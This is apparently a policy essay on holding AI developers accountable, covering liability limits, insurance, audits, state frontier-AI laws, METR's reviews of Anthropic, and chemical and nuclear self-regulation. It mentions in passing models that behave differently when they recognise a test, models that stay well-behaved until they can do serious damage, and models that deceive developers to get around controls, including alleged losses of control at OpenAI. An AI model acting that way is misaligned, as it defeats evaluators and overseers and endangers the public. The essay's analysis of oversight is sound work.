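Character.AI, which investors once valued at $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with between $50 million and $100 million in assets. In a court filing, the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Families who have not settled will probably have to compete with its other creditors.

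The company's founders and dozens of its employees moved to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, weeks before the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The boy's mother also sued Google and the founders, so the founders' move did not shield them from litigation.

A catastrophe could bankrupt even the largest AI company. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, a million deaths would amount to a $13 trillion loss. A company able to pay $200 billion would bear less than 2% of that loss.

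In the worst cases, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue. Executives would still have a reason to avoid a disaster that could kill them. But that reason does not come from the law, and it reflects the value they place on their own lives rather than on the lives of everyone else at risk.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a $13 trillion catastrophe from 0.02% to 0.01%, but would cost the company $1 billion in business lost to a competitor. The tests would prevent $1.3 billion of expected harm but save the company only $20 million in expected liability, so it would release the model without them. Making the competitor equally liable would not help much, since it would also have only $20 million to gain from testing.

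### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance for harm they could not pay for themselves. Shavell showed that this works well if insurers can see how careful a company is and base premiums on it. In the first example, the firm with $3.6 billion would raise its spending on care from $50 million to $90 million, because taking more care would lower its premium. But if the insurer could not observe its care, the fully insured firm would spend nothing on care. The insurer would expect this and charge about $1 billion, which might discourage the firm from selling the product.

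An insurer could check whether an AI company keeps its monitors switched on, but would find it harder to predict whether staff will stop a test when an alert arrives. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping one. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a $13 trillion claim would bankrupt them too.

Governments could instead allow companies to operate only if they have enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell objects that this would exclude firms that could cover the average harm from their activity but not the worst case. In AI, it would favor the largest companies. Governments could also extend liability to parent companies or major investors, which helps if those parties have money to lose and enough control to insist on safer practices.

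### Punitive damages after smaller incidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks while they still can. When a smaller accident shows that a company took such a risk, a court would add punitive damages for the larger harm that could have happened.

Suppose a company's model has a 0.01% chance of causing the $13 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1.3 billion, but the company would bear only $20 million of it. If the same weakness has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident first, punitive damages of $12.8 billion after that accident would cover the remaining $1.28 billion in expectation. The company could pay this, and it would have a reason to fix the weakness before any accident.

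Those damages would be 1,280 times the harm actually done. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so the law would probably have to change. Courts would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a tenfold error would change the damages by billions. Companies would have a strong motive to hide small accidents. And the method works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent catastrophes, which may not be true of a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage.

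### Approval before deployment

A regulator could require companies to show that a model is safe enough before they release it. This requirement does not depend on companies being able to pay damages or victims being able to sue afterwards. If the rule covers all competitors, none of them loses business by being the only one to test thoroughly.

The regulator would need to know which tests to require, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Delays would also keep useful products from the public, and companies in countries without such a rule could move ahead. Shavell notes that a firm that follows safety regulations does not pay for the harm that remains. It may therefore sell products whose risks outweigh their benefits. Keeping liability alongside approval would help with harm that the firm can afford to pay for.

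Approval before release would also come too late for accidents during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. To prevent these, a regulator would have to approve dangerous experiments as well as finished products, and would first need to know that a company was planning such experiments.

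## Audits, disclosure rules and incident reports

Disclosure rules, audits and incident reports let outsiders see some of what a company is doing, including experiments that a regulator might otherwise never hear about. Studies of factories and other workplaces show that this kind of scrutiny can reduce harm. For AI, most of the evidence so far is about whether companies and regulators follow the rules.

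### From disclosure to safer practice

Suppose a law makes software firms disclose how often their hiring tools reject good applicants. An independent auditor checks a firm's figure, and a regulator then judges whether the error rate is acceptable. If it isn't, the firm faces consequences, such as a fine or lost customers, and improves the tool.

Each of these steps can fail. The firm may decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing. The auditor may depend on the firm for fees, or see only the data the firm selects. The regulator may have no agreed standard for an acceptable error rate. A fine may cost less than a better tool, so the firm pays the fine. Or the firm may test the tool on easier applications, which improves the published number but doesn't change the tool.

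The people who should judge a disclosure can also overlook it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report revealed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Most press coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

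Small weaknesses in the steps add up. If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 33% of the time, and making one step perfect would raise this only to 41%. But a company that expects the sequence to work may fix its product before anyone asks, so scrutiny can prevent harm even if the regulator rarely fines anyone.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

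In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many polluting plants must have an auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers remeasure some of the same emissions. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

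Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

Plants with the new kind of auditor also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or disconnect its electricity, and mostly did so to extreme polluters, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed.

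A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that more frequent inspections alone do much less. Duflo and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of official inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting of the extra visits, since inspectors who chose for themselves went to the plants they suspected of the worst violations.

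### Workplace inspections in California

Random inspections worked better in California, where the state's workplace safety agency used them in dangerous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or drove firms out of business.

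This study is close to a direct test of whether accountability reduces harm when people already have control. A factory owner can put a guard on a saw, and an inspector can see that the guard is missing, order the owner to add it and issue a fine. But inspectors may also have pointed out dangers that owners had not noticed, which would increase control as well as accountability, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

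### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results apply most directly to how AI companies choose and pay their auditors. An AI auditor who needs the next contract has the same reason to be lenient as one who measures factory pollution. A regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on the industry, and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests, none of which requires understanding how a model works internally.

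The measurements are harder to apply to AI. The Gujarat engineers could compare a reading with a numerical limit, and California's inspectors knew what an unguarded saw looked like. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether an AI model would help with a cyberattack or evade its developer's controls. A second audit catches an auditor who misreports a result, but if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, both audit teams will honestly report the same misleading result.

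It would also be much harder to find out whether AI inspections work. Injuries were common enough for researchers to detect a 9.4% drop across 818 workplaces. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and catastrophes are rare, so a similar comparison would reveal little about whether inspections prevent them. Hiring software would be easier to study this way because thousands of employers use it and make many hiring decisions.

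### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools tested for bias every year by an independent auditor. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law does not require a comparison by age, so an audit could miss the bias that kept the 58-year-old applicant in the earlier example from getting an interview.

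*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, so an employer can say that its recruiters make the real decisions.

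Nearly all the published audits reported that each group's selection rate was at least 80% of the highest group's rate, which meets a common rule of thumb. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover its tool.

Auditors also have wide discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the rules don't specify how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. An auditor may test the software alone or the whole hiring process, including recruiters. The results could differ if recruiters correct the software's bias or add their own. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that data reliability and the range of groups covered need attention. They work for a company that sells auditing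 software, so they know the problem well but have a commercial interest in it.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among the same companies.

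According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had little reason to complain.

This law sets no minimum for the selection rates, so an employer can publish a poor audit result and keep using the tool, although it may then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. An employer that fails to audit or notify can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and fines can build up for each day of use. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois has directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and employers there must also notify people that they use it.

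The comptroller's review may improve enforcement. The city department agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce more aggressively in general, helped by extra money and staff. To learn whether the law has made hiring fairer, researchers would have to compare outcomes for applicants, as the Gujarat researchers compared emissions from factories.

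### State laws for developers of advanced AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the companies that build the most capable models. These laws turn parts of companies' voluntary safety policies into legal duties.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which could help address dangers that appear before release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

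Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report many of the more than 80 losses of control that the state's attorney general alleges occurred there.

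The deadline also depends on someone recognizing the incident, and OpenAI's staff took from May to July to understand what their agents' message board meant. A company that investigates less thoroughly may find fewer incidents to report, so a high count could be a sign of careful investigation as much as of danger.

SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not clearly extend to telling an outside evaluator, which was the kind of contact at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Reporting to the attorney general is therefore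 legally safer for an employee than reporting to an evaluator such as METR, even if METR would understand the problem sooner.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

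Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat.

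There is little public evidence on compliance yet. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. California's later suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on other laws, so it may not settle how courts will interpret SB 53. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. The New York and Illinois laws have no track record yet.

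The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a company would lose $1 billion in business by testing for three more months, so a $1 million fine is a thousandth of what it would save by skipping that testing. The laws will probably work more through publicity, lawsuits and better-informed regulators than through fines.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can notice when a disclosure is accurate but unhelpful. Anthropic said in its August report that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, the evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's July incident, read a private version of the report.

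*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

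Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it made the acceleration sound smaller than the company's own evidence suggested. Only someone who had seen the private figures could tell. The understatement matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

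METR had also challenged the company's previous report, from February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, although earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published both its original review and a version that took those changes into account.

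METR had far more access for its larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on computing, staffing and internal test results. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

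The public cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered. But another expert who doubts the estimate cannot repeat the analysis, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

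Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself increase risk, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, and suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A regulator bound to secrecy or a second evaluator could check the evidence, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the measurements.

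METR also depends on the companies it reviews in ways that the new Gujarat auditors did not. It takes no payment for these reviews, but says that AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. Anthropic decides whether to give METR access and can refuse particular requests. The terms vary between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic could edit a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR (2026) signed off on it.

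METR's criticism in November brought no formal penalty, because METR has no power to impose one. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The review may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic could also have reached it from its own data.

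### Whether more rules can weaken control

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), a preprint posted in August, argues that growing regulation can leave organizations with more committees, policies and reports but less real control over their AI systems. The paper is conceptual, with no data of its own, and calls for others to test its six propositions.

It suggests four ways this could happen. A hospital responding to new rules might divide decisions about a diagnostic tool among its lawyers, security staff, data managers and doctors, so that nobody has clear authority to switch it off. The hospital might create an ethics committee that can advise but not veto. It might buy compliance services and AI tools from outside suppliers, and so depend more on systems it cannot inspect. Staff who fear liability might wait for approval while a faulty tool stays in use.

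Organizational researchers have long held that formal rules can exist without affecting daily work. The inversion hypothesis is the stronger claim that the rules themselves reduce control. A hospital's useless ethics committee would support the older idea, but it would support inversion only if the hospital could act faster or more effectively before it set up the committee.

Control at OpenAI was divided before the July 2026 break-in, which fits part of the hypothesis, but the published accounts do not show that regulation caused the division. OpenAI's new rule on pausing activities after severe alerts gives on-call staff clearer authority to act, so adding rules does not have to divide authority further.

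The Gujarat and California studies count against any general claim that formal scrutiny backfires. They do not refute the hypothesis, which applies mainly to organizations with complex AI, heavy dependence on suppliers and weak internal authority. Unlike a factory owner installing a saw guard, such an organization may need a software company's permission to make a safety change.

A useful test would measure how long comparable organizations take to stop a faulty AI system before and after a new rule. If the hypothesis is right, the organizations that had to add the most oversight would become slower. Comparing heavily and lightly regulated organizations would not settle the question. Banks and hospitals, for example, face many rules, but their complicated systems and reliance on outside suppliers would weaken their control even without regulation.

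## Voluntary commitments and shared governance

Regulators struggle to keep up with AI, so Grote and colleagues argue that in the meantime developers, users and their managers have to agree among themselves who controls a system and who answers for it. This is the most contestable part of the theory, because companies would have to accept accountability voluntarily. Case studies show that such agreements can form, but research on the chemical industry gives reason to doubt that they reduce harm without outside pressure.

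### What would make the parties cooperate

Under shared governance, people who are accountable for their own decisions also hold others accountable. A radiologist, for example, answers to her patients for a diagnosis, but she also belongs to the forum where the software firm explains its tool's mistakes. Grote and colleagues expect people with both roles to look for terms that benefit everyone (propositions 3 to 6 of the theory).

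Online platforms offer a precedent for governing AI. According to a study by Chen, Richter and Patel, owners tend to run platforms such as Uber and Facebook centrally, while participants more often govern shared infrastructure such as the internet together. A general-purpose AI model resembles both. Thousands of firms may build on it, as they do on the internet, but one company owns it and would have to give something up to share its governance.

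Grote and colleagues hope that firms will cooperate once they see that pure self-interest leaves everyone worse off, but a firm that sees this can still have a reason not to cooperate. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and a scandal at one damages them all. A precaution costs a firm $30 million and saves the industry $100 million on average, or $10 million per firm. If all ten firms take the precaution, each pays $30 million and saves $100 million. But each would do better by letting the other nine pay, because its own precaution saves it only $10 million.

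If the industry had only two firms, each would gain $50 million from its own precaution and would take it without any agreement. The economist Mancur Olson argued more generally in 1965 that cooperation is easier in small groups and in groups where one member has a lot at stake. This is encouraging for AI, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models. However, the calculation includes only the industry's own losses, and firms lose nothing if a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone and nobody finds out.

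### Negotiating over a hiring tool

One of the theory's best examples of negotiation comes from research by Van den Broek, Levina and Sergeeva, which Grote and colleagues summarize. A company assigned data scientists to develop an AI hiring tool. The data scientists needed records of existing employees' performance, so the company asked managers and employees to hand over their performance assessments, and this request caused tension.

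The personnel department acted as a go-between. It tried to persuade managers and employees that data would lead to better hiring decisions, and it explained to the data scientists which records they could not have for legal and ethical reasons. It also set a new company-wide standard for performance evaluations because the data scientists needed suitable data.

Control and accountability both shifted during these talks. The data scientists had to accept limits on what they could collect, and managers presumably lost some freedom in assessing their staff. A contract signed at the start could hardly have settled all this, which supports Grote and colleagues' view that the parties have to keep negotiating as a system develops. The case also suggests a gap in the six propositions, since none mentions a go-between who understands both sides.

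It is less clear how freely the parties agreed. The personnel department was persuading people to support a project the company had already started, and an employer can order its managers to cooperate, which a hospital cannot do with its software supplier. Grote and colleagues also do not report whether using the tool led to better hires or fairer treatment of applicants. If managers had underrated older staff, a common evaluation form would have made the ratings easier to compare without making them fair.

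### Choosing a model everyone understood

The contact-tracing project has better evidence about results. Stanford HAI's *Closing Language Gaps To Improve COVID-19 Tracing* (2021) reports that language barriers in Santa Clara County, California, made contact tracing harder and contributed to health disparities affecting Latino residents. Researchers at Stanford University and the county's health department built a tool that predicted which language an infected person needed, so that a tracer who spoke it could take the case.

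*Designing Accountable Health Care Algorithms* (Lu, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers and the department developed the tool together and consulted the people involved, which led them to the simpler, slightly less accurate model mentioned earlier. The county reports in *A language-matching model to improve equity and efficiency of COVID-19 contact tracing* that the tool cut the time needed to complete a case by 14 hours in a randomized trial.

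The trial tested whether the tool helped, without comparing the simple model with a more complex one, or a tool built through consultation with one built without it. The 14-hour result therefore shows that a model can be both understandable and useful, but not that negotiation made it safer.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. University researchers have much less reason than a software vendor to keep a model secret. Grote and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that vendors profit from selling complex models to customers who cannot check how accurate they are. Mistakes probably did little harm, since a second tracer could call back if the first spoke the wrong language. A hospital might be less willing to give up accuracy for clarity in a tool that detects tumours.

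Case studies like these can show that agreement is possible and how people reached it, but not how often such talks succeed, particularly if researchers are more likely to write about projects that went well. To learn whether negotiation reduces harm, researchers need to compare many organizations that made a commitment with similar ones that did not. The chemical industry offers such a comparison.

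### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 only 14% had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

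King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a firm had to cut. A firm could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. A board member described this approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

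King and Lenox saw three ways the programme might still work. Chief executives could embarrass laggards at meetings, firms could come to share new values, and firms could teach each other better methods. These are close to the shared norm and information sharing that Grote and colleagues rely on. But a dirty firm might join because membership made it look like everyone else.

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. In one analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for lasting differences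 between firms, membership had no significant effect on improvement.

Improvement in the industry's toxic emissions sped up after 1990 among firms outside the programme, but not among members. The trade association could still truthfully have pointed to great progress, because the industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

Members may have differed from non-members before joining, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that few plants changed membership status, which makes it hard to measure the effect of joining. They therefore looked for pressures that would push a company to join without directly changing what a particular plant emitted. For example, if regulators make a company clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper, but its plant in Louisiana emits as much as before. This method works only if the company does not carry cleaner technology from one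 plant to the other.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care made plants pollute 15.9% more than equivalent plants outside it, after weighting for toxicity. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all plants, so the difference is roughly four years of progress. Perhaps membership protected firms from the scrutiny that pushed others to improve.

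The same economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimate that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69%. When they matched similar plants, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Firms may need less outside pressure to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, because an explosion hurts the firm itself and makes the news, while steady pollution mostly hurts the neighbours. Shared knowledge may be enough to help firms prevent accidents.

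That explanation fits a distinction King and Lenox draw. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, but the chemical firms were mainly protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve without fixing the underlying problem. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that accidents did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. An AI industry pledge might similarly calm investors and customers whether or not it makes any model safer.

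In 2005, the association began requiring its members to get outside certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. The auditors in Gujarat had more effect on pollution, but they measured emissions against a legal limit, and the regulator could close a plant.

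### Inspections by rivals in nuclear power

American nuclear companies made self-regulation much stricter. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experts from its own staff and from other power companies to review every US reactor about every two years. Chief executives receive the criticism in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Once a year, they also see every plant ranked from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

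The companies accepted this because they believed an accident at one would damage them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees judged the arrangement a surprising success. Chemical firms also shared a reputation, but INPO's members let people from outside each plant check its work.

INPO's members also answered to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, notes that INPO had no legal authority over its members and was never meant to replace the NRC. The auditors found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's reviews in place of its own inspections. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that nobody may build or run a nuclear plant without the NRC's approval and that operators must report significant events to it. King and Lenox add that INPO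 twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

The industry's record is good, but nobody can say how much of that is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's former head, James Ellis, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

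AI companies would find peer inspection harder to accept than utilities did. Most American utilities had regional monopolies when INPO began, so they lost little by showing each other their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers, and Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's public report because it could have helped other developers. Inspectors from a competitor would see that kind of evidence. AI companies might be more willing to accept independent inspectors bound to secrecy.

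### Promises by AI companies

At a summit in South Korea in 2024, sixteen technology companies pledged to publish safety frameworks for measuring AI risks. Grote and colleagues suggest that the companies may have seen benefits for everyone, such as fewer errors and liability claims. The companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter laws, as the chemical industry's trade association had long tried to do.

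A pledge to publish a framework has the same weakness as the Responsible Care codes, because each company decides how demanding its own framework is. A company can keep the pledge by publishing weak limits, or publish strict ones and relax them later. The number of published frameworks is therefore a weak measure of safety. A better measure would be how often a company delayed or changed a release because its framework required it.

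Written commitments still let outsiders check whether a company keeps them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework only because OpenAI had published one. But such a dispute remains unresolved without a judge that both sides accept.

Competition gives companies the most reason to break these promises when the promises matter most. In the earlier example, three more months of testing cost a company $1 billion in lost business, so a company that kept a promise to test would lose a lot of money if its competitor did not do the same. It could promise to wait only as long as others wait, but then the least careful company would decide how long everyone tests. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes it riskier to ignore a framework but leaves companies a lot of freedom over what to put in one.

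### Who is missing from the negotiations

The people an AI system is used to assess usually have no part in these agreements. Grote and colleagues call job applicants and bank customers a crucial group, and reply that the theory covers their interests indirectly, since matching control with accountability should lead to good outcomes and prevent bad ones. But this assumes what the theory is supposed to show. It also leaves open whose idea of a good outcome counts. An employer may be satisfied with software that fills vacancies quickly, even if it wrongly rejects a well-qualified 58-year-old.

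Negotiating for joint gains can even make outsiders worse off. Suppose an employer and a software firm save $200,000 by not testing how accurate a hiring tool is for different age groups, and share the savings. Older applicants lose $500,000 in wages as a result. Both firms benefit from the deal, and being more open with each other would not change that.

Insiders sometimes speak up for people with less power. Grote and colleagues cite a study by Myers of developers who built a system for workers to report operational problems. The developers designed it so that workers could also raise problems they wanted solved, even when this went against their managers' interests. But such help depends on the conscience of individual developers, and developers could do little for applicants they never hear from.

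Grote and colleagues also allow that shared governance could strengthen other parties, such as regulators. A regulator or an applicants' organization could join the talks over a hiring tool. To hold the firms accountable, it would need access to the test results and some way to impose consequences.

### Why a powerful firm would give up control

Powerful firms can resist sharing control or information. Besides Uber, Grote and colleagues mention Tesla. The US road safety regulator struggled to learn about Tesla's Autopilot after several severe accidents. Grote and colleagues still expect some powerful firms to share control, partly because accepting accountability protects a firm's reputation. They add that a simpler system can give a firm a competitive advantage if it is easier to adapt to the firm's needs.

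Grote and colleagues argue that shared norms may work better than laws, which are hard to enforce when so many parties influence an AI system. But they still want regulators involved. Regulators could, for example, develop ways to measure whether companies take accountability seriously, as they have in other dangerous industries. Grote and colleagues leave open whether self-regulation can reduce AI risks.

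Grote and colleagues' case is stronger when regulators have real power. King, who studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also assess compliance impartially, often through third parties, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. Grote and colleagues' proposals are most detailed about negotiation, but the chemical firms in Responsible Care already met often.

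Customers can sometimes press AI developers to be accountable. A hospital that can choose among several diagnostic tools can refuse to buy one whose maker will not explain the tool's errors. A small hospital that depends on a single supplier lacks this leverage, but a group of hospitals buying together might have it.

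## How the claim could be tested

If a group of hospitals made its supplier explain a diagnostic tool's errors, control and accountability would probably match better. To find out whether fewer patients were harmed, researchers would need a test that the theory could fail, but Grote and colleagues don't say how to measure control, accountability or risk.

### Measuring control and accountability

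Researchers should score control and accountability before they know the outcomes, so that their measure of alignment is not circular. After an accident, investigators look for things the operator could not see or nobody had to answer for, and they usually find some, but nobody looks after a year without accidents. If researchers judged alignment this way, "aligned" would come to mean "nothing went wrong", and no result could count against the theory.

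The easiest way to measure control is to ask people about it, but their answers can be wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which studied AI assistance for reporting illegal online content, asked participants whether they felt in control and could easily override the AI's suggestions. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-question scale for how predictable a system seems and compared 200 people's scores with how well they predicted what a text classifier would do. Explanations changed how predictable the system seemed but not how well people predicted it. Making the system more random worsened people's predictions without making it seem less predictable. A hospital that relied on questionnaires might therefore pay for an explanation feature that made its doctors feel in control without giving them more control.

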